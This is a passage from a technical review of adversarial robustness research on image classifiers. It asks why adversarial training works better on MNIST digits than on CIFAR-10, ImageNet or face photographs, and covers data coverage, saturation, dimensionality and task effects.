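Deb and colleagues instead trained their detector on more varied examples. Their system, FaceGuard, uses a second network to generate changes that stop a face from matching its owner, and a term in that network's loss rewards different changes to the same photograph. The detector learns from these changes while the generator keeps improving. The trained detector identified six attacks it had never seen with 99.81% accuracy on LFW. A third network removes the changes, which raised the share of attacked same-person pairs that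 ArcFace accepted from 34.27% to 77.46%. The first detector therefore failed on PGD because of its narrow training, and its failure doesn't mean that adversarial faces are hard to detect.

Detecting known attacks is different from resisting new ones. The six attacks were designed to fool ArcFace, and an attacker who also knew the detector could search for changes that fool both. Thakur and colleagues saw the same problem when they retrained classifiers on a fixed set. If the patterns are easier to detect on ImageNet, detectability is a poor guide to the gain from adversarial training, which has been larger on digits.

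## Do the training images cover the test images?

Adversarial training makes a network robust on the pictures it learns from, but robust accuracy is measured on pictures it has never seen. If few training pictures resemble a test picture, the robustness may not extend to it. This explanation fits small colour photographs fairly well. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network can resist attacks on nearly all of its training pictures but on fewer than half of the test pictures, while on MNIST the two percentages are close. Other evidence fits less well. The best-known experiment on digits seems to have revealed the network's brightness thresholds rather than a shortage of training digits, and robust accuracy on ImageNet doubled without more training pictures.

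### Distance to the nearest training images

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed the coverage explanation in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. To measure how far a test picture x lies from the training set, they compared embeddings, because pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures show similar things. They found the five training pictures with the closest embeddings and averaged the distances:

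$$D(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big\|h(x)-h(x_i)\big\|_2$$

Here h(x) is the embedding of x from a late layer of a network, and x₁ to x₅ are the five nearest training images.

They then ran a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on adversarially trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Within each dataset, the attack succeeded more often on test pictures that lay farther from the training set. The trend was similar when the embeddings came from an ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 it held with 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours instead of five. The same trend appeared for a network trained on German traffic signs.

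This trend is only weak evidence that poor coverage causes the vulnerability. A badly written 4 that looks like a 9 is far from most training 4s and also easy to turn into a 9, and more training digits would not make it less ambiguous.

### Divergence between training and test sets

Zhang and colleagues also compared each training set as a whole with its test set. They reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions, estimated each set's density in that space, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities, which is zero when they are identical. The attack success rates below include only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

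| | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, in brightness levels | 25.5 | 76.5 | 8 |
| Clean accuracy | 86.1% | 98.2% | 87.0% |
| Attack success | 6.4% | 9.7% | 37.9% |
| Divergence, adversarially trained embedding | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.571 |
| Divergence, ordinary embedding | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
| Mean distance to training pictures, normalized | 0.423 | 0.399 | 0.672 |

Attack success rises with divergence across the three datasets, but the attack budgets differ. Zhang and colleagues gave Fashion-MNIST a third of the MNIST budget because a larger one lowered accuracy too much, then concluded that clothing is easier to defend than digits. But when they tested certified networks at the same budget of 0.1, attacks succeeded on 2.15% of digits and 6.85% of clothing pictures. With another training method and an ℓ2 budget of 2, the figures were 12.2% and 31.4%. Digits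 therefore seem easier to defend at equal budgets, so the divergence ranks these two datasets in the wrong order. The mean distance ranks them correctly, by a small margin.

The large divergence for CIFAR-10 also depends on the embedding. It is 4.8 times the MNIST figure with adversarially trained networks but only 1.5 times with ordinary ones. A network that overfits its training images may embed them differently from new images, so the divergence of 0.571 could be a result of poor robustness on new images rather than its cause. The ordinary embedding is the fairer measure, and it leaves a much smaller difference to explain the results.

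### Blind spots on digits

Zhang and colleagues next looked for blind spots, which are valid images that the training data barely cover and that a network classifies accurately but not robustly. They created these images by lowering the contrast of test digits and, in some tests, also brightening them. Their pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, so multiplying by 0.7 and adding 0.15 turns black into 0.3 on the usual 0–1 scale and leaves white at 1.

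The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained still classified 98.1% of these greyer digits correctly, but attacks with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on 99.95% of them, compared with 9.7% of the original digits. Reducing the budget to 0.21, in proportion to the contrast, made no difference.

When Zhang and colleagues lowered the contrast of the digits to 0.7 without the extra brightening, attack success rose to 98.6%, yet the digits were hardly any farther from the training set than before. Their distance measure therefore does not support their conclusion that the greyer digits had left the region the training data cover.

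The network's thresholds are a better explanation, because training only taught it to ignore background values up to 0.3. The background of a greyer digit starts above zero, so the same attack can raise it above 0.3. The table sorts all the MNIST results by the highest value an attacked background pixel can reach.

| Background before attack | Budget | Highest background value under attack | Attack success |
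|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65% and 94.85% (two contrasts) |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98.60% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 99.55% |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 99.95% |

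Attack success never falls as this value rises, whatever the contrast or the budget. It passes 50% at about 0.34. Schott and colleagues could fool the network on half of the unaltered digits with changes of about that size. Fashion-MNIST follows almost the same pattern, with attack success rising from 6.4% when the background can reach 0.10 to 62.6% when it can reach 0.20.

In one sense, the training images do not cover the greyer digits, since no training digit has a grey background. Adding a few thousand digits with grey backgrounds might fix this, but adding a million more ordinary digits would not. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have too few training images, because their test photographs have not been shifted in this way.

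### The robust generalisation gap

A more direct test compares robustness on the training pictures with robustness on the test pictures. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) gives the usual definition of the robust generalisation gap for an attack A:

$$\text{Gap}_A = R_A^{\text{train}} - R_A^{\text{test}}$$

R is robust accuracy, measured with the same attack on both sets.

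Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues plotted robust accuracy on training and test images in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was about 90%, close to the training figure. On CIFAR-10, the network resisted attacks on almost every training image but on only 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 points. It classified 87% of clean test images correctly, so the attacks caused most of the errors on attacked test images.

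This is the best evidence for the coverage explanation. It doesn't depend on a choice of embedding, and it rules out the idea that the CIFAR-10 network was too small to be robust on its training pictures. But it doesn't show why the robustness failed to carry over to the test pictures. A small gap also isn't necessarily good, since a network that assigns every picture the same label has a gap near zero.

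The gap usually widens as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured the resulting loss of robustness to PGD attacks in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The table compares each network at its most robust point with the same network after further training.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy, best → final | Clean accuracy, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 levels | 61.0% → 54.4% | 89.8% → 90.0% |
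| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 56.8% → 48.6% | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 28.1% → 21.4% | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 37.3% → 14.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% |

The problem therefore exists on ImageNet too, and looks worse there. But something besides overfitting to the attacked pictures may have contributed, because the ImageNet network, unlike the others, also lost 13.5 points of clean accuracy, and its final robust accuracy varied by about nine points from one epoch to the next.

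Perturbation budgets can't explain why digits overfit less. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe at larger budgets and fairly mild at a budget of 2 levels. Yet MNIST has by far the largest budget and the smallest gap.

If a shortage of pictures causes the gap, more pictures should help. Rice and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 web photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, ten times as many pictures as in the original training set. The best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Penalties on large weights and two kinds of augmentation, which only alters existing pictures, reached between 51.4% and 53.7%. Of the remedies they tried, only the extra pictures clearly improved on stopping training early.

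Adversarial training can make a network less accurate under attack when there are very few training pictures. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes an experiment with 20 training pictures of birds and an attack that changes the lighting. Under attack, the adversarially trained network got 33.5% of test pictures wrong, compared with 29.1% for an ordinary network. With many training pictures, adversarial training helped.

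### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt and colleagues used two simple models of data to study why robustness might take more examples. In the first, the Gaussian model, each picture has d pixels and a label y of +1 or −1:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

The vector θ is the average picture of class +1, with pixel values of magnitude about 1, and z is random noise. The noise level σ can be as high as a small constant times d^{1/4}, so you can learn almost nothing about the class from a single pixel.

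One training picture is enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier uses that picture, multiplied by its label, as its weights. With 10,000 pixels and a σ of 5, a new picture from class +1 gets an average score of 10,000, and noise moves it by about 2,600, so wrong answers are very rare.

An attacker who can change every pixel by ε = 0.25 moves each one in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. Most of each weight is noise left over from the single training picture, and the weights have an average size of about 4.1. Across 10,000 pixels, the attack lowers the score by about 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or 10,200, which is enough to cancel it. Averaging four training pictures halves the noise in the weights and reduces the drop to about 5,400, so the score stays safely positive.

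More generally, with n training pictures the noise part of the attack lowers the score by roughly εσd/√n. For this to stay below d, n has to exceed roughly ε²σ². At the highest noise level, that gives

$$n \approx c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where c is a constant. A picture with 100 times as many pixels then needs about ten times as many examples, while ordinary learning still needs one. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other learning method can do much better. With fewer examples than this formula requires, divided by a factor of log d, any method is close to guessing under attack.

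In their second model, every pixel is either +1 or −1 and matches its class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number of examples a linear classifier needs to become robust grows almost in proportion to d. A threshold can set every negative value to −1 and every other value to +1. This undoes any change smaller than 1, as rounding does for most digit pixels, so one example is then enough for robustness as well.

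The theory therefore gives a good reason why two datasets that are equally easy to classify can need very different numbers of images for robustness. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives a similar summary of later theory, in which the number of dimensions unavoidably affects robust generalisation unless the data have additional structure.

The Gaussian formula can't rank real datasets by itself. With the usual budgets on the 0–1 scale, ε²√d is 2.5 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, so the formula would predict that digits are much harder. Real photographs also have far more structure than Gaussian noise, and a network's design can exploit some of it. Still, robustness needed more data in experiments. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

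### Coverage in pixel space

*On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) studies a classifier that gives each picture the label of the nearest training picture. It proves that if two classes are a distance d apart, the classifier's robust test accuracy at a budget of d/2 approaches 100% as the number of training pictures grows without limit. This happens because the training pictures eventually cover the test pictures so well that each test picture has a training picture of its own class very close to it.

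Suppose a test picture is a distance r from the nearest training picture of its own class and at least d from every picture of another class. An attack of size ε can increase the first distance to at most r + ε and reduce the second to no less than d − ε. A nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore certain to be right if r is less than d − 2ε. With the ℓ∞ distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes, this limit is about 0.14 for MNIST and 0.15 for both CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

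Each test image would therefore need a training image within about 37 brightness levels of it at every pixel. Even digit images don't meet this requirement, because moving a stroke sideways by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white. None of the datasets here covers its test images this closely, so the MNIST network's robustness must come from what it learned about digits in general.

Yang and colleagues also found that, apart from a few very noisy images, test images lie more than 2ε from training images of other classes. Coverage depends on the distance to training images of the same class, which this comparison doesn't measure.

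### The claim that adversarial training cannot scale

Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training "cannot scale" to data with many underlying dimensions, because no practical number of pictures would cover all the blind spots. They gave this as the reason for its limited success on ImageNet, but did not take measurements on that dataset.

Later results contradict the strong form of this claim. A typical robust ImageNet network in 2019 had 29% robust accuracy, and the best now have about 71%. Much of this progress came without new data. Of the 30 robust ImageNet networks that Bunzel compared, 29 used no extra training pictures, and their robust accuracies range from 26% to more than 60%. If the number of pictures had set the limit, better training methods and larger networks could not have more than doubled robust accuracy. Heavy augmentation creates new versions of the training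 pictures, which could count as better coverage, but it explained only a small part of the progress in the tests by Singh and colleagues.

The weaker claim, that photographs need more data than digits to reach the same robustness, is still plausible. The ImageNet record relies on either a billion web pictures or synthetic ones. Even at a budget of only 4 levels, it falls short of what a small network achieved on 60,000 digits at 76.5 levels.

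### More pictures or larger networks

Progress on ImageNet has come from both more data and larger networks. The AdvXL experiments by Wang and colleagues partly separated the two effects. Extra images helped even without longer training, and they increased the benefit of larger networks. Longer training on ImageNet alone had given diminishing returns, so the extra images also seem to help by making longer training worthwhile.

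The benefit also depends on the type of network. Trained on ImageNet alone, the base-size ConvNeXt scored 54.2% and the comparable transformer scored 52.5%. With larger versions of both networks and 400 million web pictures, the transformer scored 62.2% and the ConvNeXt 58.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues ran a much cleaner experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained eight convolutional networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, using almost every picture only once. They then described the loss with the formula

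$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of pictures. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are.

With realistic pictures, data and network size were about equally important. Given 100 times as much computing, it is best to make the network about 9 times as large and use about 11 times as many pictures. With the least realistic pictures, the network should grow about 29 times and the data only 3.5 times, because adding more of these pictures helps little. The previous best network was too large for its training set. With the same amount of training computing, a network with 79 million weights and more pictures reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a percentage point more than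 the older network, which had 267 million weights.

The formula also implies that better coverage can't solve the whole problem, because robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data. That estimate extrapolates a long way, but a check of the pictures supports it. Three members of the team and the chatbot GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network misclassified. The researchers judged that 727 of them no longer clearly showed the labelled object, so no amount of training data could teach a network to label them correctly. Leaving those out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

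In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) found that network size had a larger effect than the amount of training data. Across 36 image models, ten times as much data lowered attack success by 3.2% on average, and ten times as many weights lowered it by 13.4%. These results have little bearing on adversarial training, because most of the models were trained in the ordinary way and the tests used noise, masks and similar changes instead of gradient attacks.

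### People outside the training set

Face verification is a hard case for the coverage explanation, because most or all of the people in the test photographs are absent from the training set. Yet after adversarial training, fooling the RobFR networks required changes to the photographs six or seven times as large. Robustness can therefore extend to people the network never trained on, even if accuracy on unaltered photographs falls.

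More people in the training set did not clearly help either. In Zhong and Deng's experiments, the adversarially trained network that learned from about 85,000 people was easier to fool at ε = 5 than those that learned from about 10,000. The training sets differ in other ways, so the extra people may not be the cause. The comparison also doesn't show how close the test faces were to the training faces, which is what the coverage explanation is about. Faces share a layout, so a new person's face may lie closer to the training data than a new photograph of a familiar kind of object does.

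## Do pixel values, dimension or the task explain the difference?

Pixel values explain a good part of the difference between digits and small photographs. When researchers pushed the pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures towards 0 or 1 and retrained the network, robust accuracy rose from 43% to almost 80%. The task also matters, because networks given the same pictures are harder to fool when they classify digits than when they classify objects. The evidence on the number of pixels is mixed. A 2026 theory about the range of inputs a network assigns to each class fits results on photographs but was not tested on digits. No published study appears to have tested any of these explanations on faces.

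The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) groups robustness research by data properties such as the number of samples, dimensionality and separation between classes. Digits and photographs differ in most of these properties, so the most useful experiments change one and hold the rest fixed.

### Saturated photographs

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the pixels of whole datasets while keeping the pictures recognizable. They then trained and tested networks on the changed pictures, so the networks never faced an unfamiliar kind of image. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which replaces each pixel value x with

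$$\hat{x} = \operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac{1}{2}$$

Setting the level p to 2 leaves pixels unchanged. Higher levels push them towards 0 or 1, so a pixel at 0.7 moves to 0.82 at p = 4 and to 0.95 at p = 16. At infinite p, every pixel becomes 0 or 1. At p = 1, pixels move towards the middle. The attack was PGD with 10 steps and a perturbation limit of 8 brightness levels.

| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, test pictures | Robust accuracy, training pictures |
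|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 71.1% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 90.3% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 99.9% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.9% |

Full saturation raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy under adversarial training fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Full saturation also destroys information, since ordinary training reaches only 80.3% accuracy on the saturated images. Saturation level 16 is the fairer test because ordinary training loses only two points of accuracy there. Robust accuracy at that level is already 79.4%.

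Rounding probably explains most of this. CIFAR-10 stores brightness in whole numbers, so the values closest to the middle are 127 and 128. At level 16 these become 0.25 and 0.75, and the attack can move a pixel by only 0.031. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would undo every permitted change and leave the fully saturated picture, on which an ordinary network scores 80.3%. Clean accuracy at level 16 after adversarial training is almost exactly the same. The network seems to have learned something close to rounding, and to discard the intermediate shades that let an ordinary network reach 92.9%.

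At level 4, rounding would still undo the attack on every pixel except those that started at 127 or 128. A robust accuracy well above 64.0% was therefore probably possible, but adversarial training did not achieve it.

Saturation also cut the robust generalisation gap from 47 points to about 20, with the same number of training pictures of the same objects. How many pictures a network needs for robustness therefore depends heavily on their pixel values, so this explanation is hard to separate from the one about coverage.

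The attacker in these tests altered the pictures after saturation, so the results don't show that saturation defends ordinary photographs. An attacker who altered a photograph before saturation could change a pixel value from 127 to 128, and saturation at level 16 would enlarge that step from 0.004 to 0.5. The best CIFAR-10 network now reaches 73.71% on unsaturated pictures, so 43% is not the limit for them.

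### Smoothed digits and edge pictures

Ding and colleagues made MNIST digits greyer by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping the average wherever it was brighter than the original, which gives each stroke a soft grey border. They also made a version with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. Ordinary training reached 98.5% to 99.3% accuracy on all versions. After adversarial training, robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 98.1% on the rounded digits, 95.1% on the originals, 89.6% after averaging over 5-by-5 blocks and 83.1% over 8-by-8 blocks. Networks with two or four times as many filters did little better on the smoothest digits, reaching 86.9% at most.

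Smoothing therefore lowered robust accuracy by 12 points, far less than the gap between digits and CIFAR-10. Even the greyest digits kept 83.1% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit almost ten times as large as the one for photographs. They still had plain backgrounds and simple shapes, so other properties of digits must matter too.

These figures come from 40-step PGD, which is too weak to give exact values on MNIST. Certified training gives firmer evidence. With one early method, Ding and colleagues could prove that at most 3.0% of rounded test digits and 37.7% of ordinary ones were misclassified or open to attack. Part of that difference is due to the method, because later certified networks are provably correct and robust on about 93% of ordinary digits.

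Fashion-MNIST allows a test with harder classes. Ding and colleagues ran an edge detector over its clothing pictures, which left thin outlines and removed all shading.

| Pictures | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines are harder to classify than the full pictures but much easier to defend, so a dataset's ordinary difficulty is a poor predictor of how much adversarial training will help. Lighting can also matter. Brightening or darkening all of CIFAR-10 hardly changed accuracy after ordinary training, but after adversarial training both ordinary and robust accuracy varied widely.

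### A reversible change of data

The same point holds in an extreme example. Suppose each of a picture's d pixel values is drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, and the label is 1 if the first value is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A classifier that checks only the first value makes no errors. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε can fool it only when the first value is within ε of 1/2, so the robust error is 2ε whatever d is, or about 6% when ε is 8 of 255 levels.

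Now apply a reversible map that turns the pictures labelled 1 into those whose values add up to more than d/2, and leaves the pictures as a whole just as random. The map loses no information, and a classifier that adds up the values again makes no errors. Its robust error, however, is at least

$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

This approaches 1 as d grows. For 3,072 values and 8 levels it is 92%, and the true figure is higher. The sum is typically about 16 from the cut-off, and an attacker who moves every value slightly in the same direction can shift it by 96.

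The result applies only to the classifier that makes no ordinary errors. One that always gives the same answer would have a robust error of only 50%. The pictures are also pure noise. So although the example proves that equally easy tasks can differ completely in robustness, it doesn't show how much of the difference between digits and photographs arises this way.

### Room for perturbation and distance between classes

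Ding and colleagues tested two simpler reasons why black and white pixels might help. One is that an attacker can't darken a black pixel or brighten a white one, which leaves less room for changes. Fully saturating CIFAR-10 pictures shrinks the volume of permitted changes by a factor of nearly 2^3000. But when they let the attack push values below 0 and above 1, robust accuracy barely moved. It fell from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original photographs and from 79.7% to 79.4% on the fully saturated ones, and stayed at 95.1% on ordinary digits. The largest drop was two points, on rounded digits. A network that applies thresholds would behave this way, since making a black pixel blacker leaves it below the threshold.

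The other reason is that saturation moves pictures of different classes farther apart. Ding and colleagues measured the distance under the ℓ2 norm from each class to the nearest pictures of other classes, and found that robust accuracy tended to rise with it. To test whether distance alone could explain robust accuracy, they reduced the contrast of original and rounded digits until the classes were exactly as close together as in smoothed digits.

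| Distance between classes | Smoothed digits | Original digits, lower contrast | Rounded digits, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Even when the distance between classes is the same, robust accuracy differs by up to nine points. In the last row, pixels in the rounded digits take only two values, about 0.1 and 0.9, which a threshold at 0.5 still separates at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Smoothing creates pixels near 0.5, which a perturbation can push across the threshold. The distance between classes doesn't reflect this.

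Ding and colleagues could not fully explain their finding, but Zimmerli still described it in 2025 as critical to research on robustness.

### Digits and objects in the same pictures

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ both in their pixels and in what the network has to recognize. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio, 2021) separated these factors by blending each CIFAR-10 picture with a digit in equal parts, then training some networks to name the digit and others the object. All the networks had ordinary training, so the results show how fragile networks are to begin with but don't measure the gain from adversarial training.

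The researchers attacked with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3 and averaged the accuracy over that range, relative to clean accuracy f(0):

$$R=\frac{1}{0.3\,f(0)}\int_0^{0.3} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A network that the attack never fools scores 1. The figures below are averages over 20 ResNet-50 networks for each task.

| Pictures | Task | Score R |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | 0.572 |
| Blended | Digits | 0.296 |
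| CIFAR-10 | Objects | 0.139 |
| Blended | Objects | 0.084 |

On the blended pictures, networks that read digits scored 3.5 times as high as networks that named objects. Two other architectures gave the same ranking. This is good evidence that the task matters, though "task" here includes what the network has to look for, and a digit is a bold, simple shape even when a photograph shows through it.

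The drop from 0.572 to 0.296 is weaker evidence about the effect of the pictures, because blending also halves the digit's contrast. The same attack is then twice as strong relative to that contrast, so some of the drop would occur even on a plain background. FGSM is also a weak attack, and Kunhardt and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack would change the differences.

### The number of pixels

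An ImageNet picture has far more pixels than a digit, and many small changes can add up, as in the reversible example. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (*Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, 2018) tested the effect of pixel count by enlarging MNIST digits, with each pixel replaced by a block of identical ones. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the digits grew. After adversarial training, however, doubling the width of the digits doubled the ℓ2 change needed to fool a network. The ℓ2 length of the whole picture also doubles, so the networks were as robust as before relative to that length.

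Shafahi and colleagues compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). The photographs were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that image complexity accounts for most of the difference between datasets. Neighbouring pixels in a digit nearly always match, so digits occupy a small part of the space of possible images, whereas photographs are more spread out.

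Enlarging a digit adds pixels but no detail, unlike taking a photograph at higher resolution. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank large pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to several sizes. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 30 kinds of food. Each figure is the size of the change, measured as a root mean square in brightness levels, at which attacks had succeeded on 90% of correctly classified pictures.

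| Picture width | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 0.94 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 128 pixels | 0.56 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 256 pixels | 0.37 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| 400 pixels | 0.33 | 1.9 | 5.7 |

Smaller changes per pixel were enough to fool the network on larger pictures, even after adversarial training. But adversarial training multiplied the change needed by roughly the same factor at every size. At least for this network and these pictures, more pixels made the network easier to fool without making adversarial training less effective. However, when the task was to tell which AI system had made a picture, the factor fell from 2.7 at 64 pixels to 2.0 at 400.

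Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. The networks' pretraining on ImageNet at a single image size may be the cause. Larger images also don't always reduce robustness, since a robust ConvNeXt-L had been more accurate under a fixed ℓ∞ budget when tested on larger ImageNet images.

### The dimension of a class

A newer theory concerns the pictures that a network accepts as members of a class, including ones that no person would. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a set for each class c:

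$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\}$$

This set contains every possible picture with D pixel values that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. If the set extends in nearly every direction, any picture of another class is probably close to it, so a small change is enough to move that picture into the set.

To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence until it passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times, compute how much the resulting pictures vary in each independent direction, and combine these variances λ₁, …, λ_D into a participation ratio:

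$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in only two directions, with variances 3 and 1, the ratio is 16/10, or 1.6.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. Across 18 networks, the ratio tended to be lower when robust accuracy was higher, and it fell to about 250 for the most robust network. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for horses, dogs and deer had ratios of 80 to 140, and some of their samples looked like those animals. Some samples from a network with 60.04% robust accuracy were also recognizable as dogs or horses, but nothing was recognizable in the samples from two networks with 43.21% and 0%. ImageNet networks showed the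 same trend, with a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

A simplified model explains why distance should fall as the set's dimension rises. It treats the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random among all pictures. Each dimension the set lacks then adds about 1/6 to its squared distance from a random picture. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every pixel value by 8 levels moves a picture a distance of only 1.74. The model therefore doesn't explain why adversarial examples are as close as they are.

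A more serious problem is that the measurement depends on how much the search alters its starting noise. An ordinary network is so easy to fool that the search barely has to alter the noise, which varies in every direction. A million samples of pure noise would give a ratio of about 3,060 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet, almost exactly the figures for the ordinary networks. For a robust network, the search has to alter the noise much more, which gives the samples a common structure and lowers the ratio. The correlation may therefore partly reflect the fact that robust networks are hard to fool, without explaining why. Salvatore and colleagues also didn't lower the dimension directly to see whether robustness increased.

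Two of the three had earlier found the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) allowed changes only along a limited number of random directions and counted how many directions they needed to reach a class. By this measure, networks that were more accurate and more robust had class sets with more dimensions. They tested robustness to corrupted data rather than to attacks, so the findings don't strictly conflict, but the sign of the relationship evidently depends on what researchers measure.

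Digits would be a hard test for the theory. The robust MNIST networks that Galloway and colleagues examined classified slightly structured noise as digits with 100% confidence. If the sets for digit classes also have many dimensions, a network could be robust without the narrow sets that the theory requires.

### Predictions for aligned faces

The predictions below are extensions of each explanation to faces, and none has had a direct test.

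Face crops consist mostly of intermediate values, because skin and shadows change gradually. If pixel values alone determined the gain, adversarial training would help about as much on faces as on other colour photographs at the same budget. But at 8 levels, robust accuracy was 69.4% for identifying ten people and 43.2% for the original CIFAR-10 pictures. The comparison is rough, since the face network had probably already seen most of the test photographs. Saturating the crops should also make them easier to defend, but it might erase the subtle shading that distinguishes similar people.

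Alignment puts everyone's eyes and mouth in nearly the same place. This should help, by Shafahi and colleagues' reasoning, because each person's photographs then occupy a smaller part of the space of possible pictures. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that robustness also requires the classes to be well separated, and alignment brings different people closer together too. With thousands of similar identities, some pairs will be very close. If distance explains the difference, robustness should fall as the number of identities grows, and more steeply for people who look alike. The crowded embeddings of adversarially trained face networks fit this prediction but don't establish it.

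Judging by the resolution experiments, face networks that work on smaller crops should withstand larger changes per pixel, as long as the people remain recognizable. The blended pictures suggest that the task should also matter, even when the photographs are the same. For example, telling whether someone wears glasses should be easier to defend than telling who they are, since glasses are a bolder feature.

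The dimension theory can be extended to face verification with little change. For CLIP, which embeds pictures and captions in a shared space, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the 90% confidence threshold with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.6 to a caption. The set of matching pictures had over 135,000 dimensions, even when the caption was gibberish. In face verification, a stored photograph would replace the caption. The theory then predicts that, at the same false-accept rate, the set of pictures accepted as a given person has fewer dimensions for a robust network than for an ordinary one. The more similar people there are to tell apart, the narrower each set would have to be.
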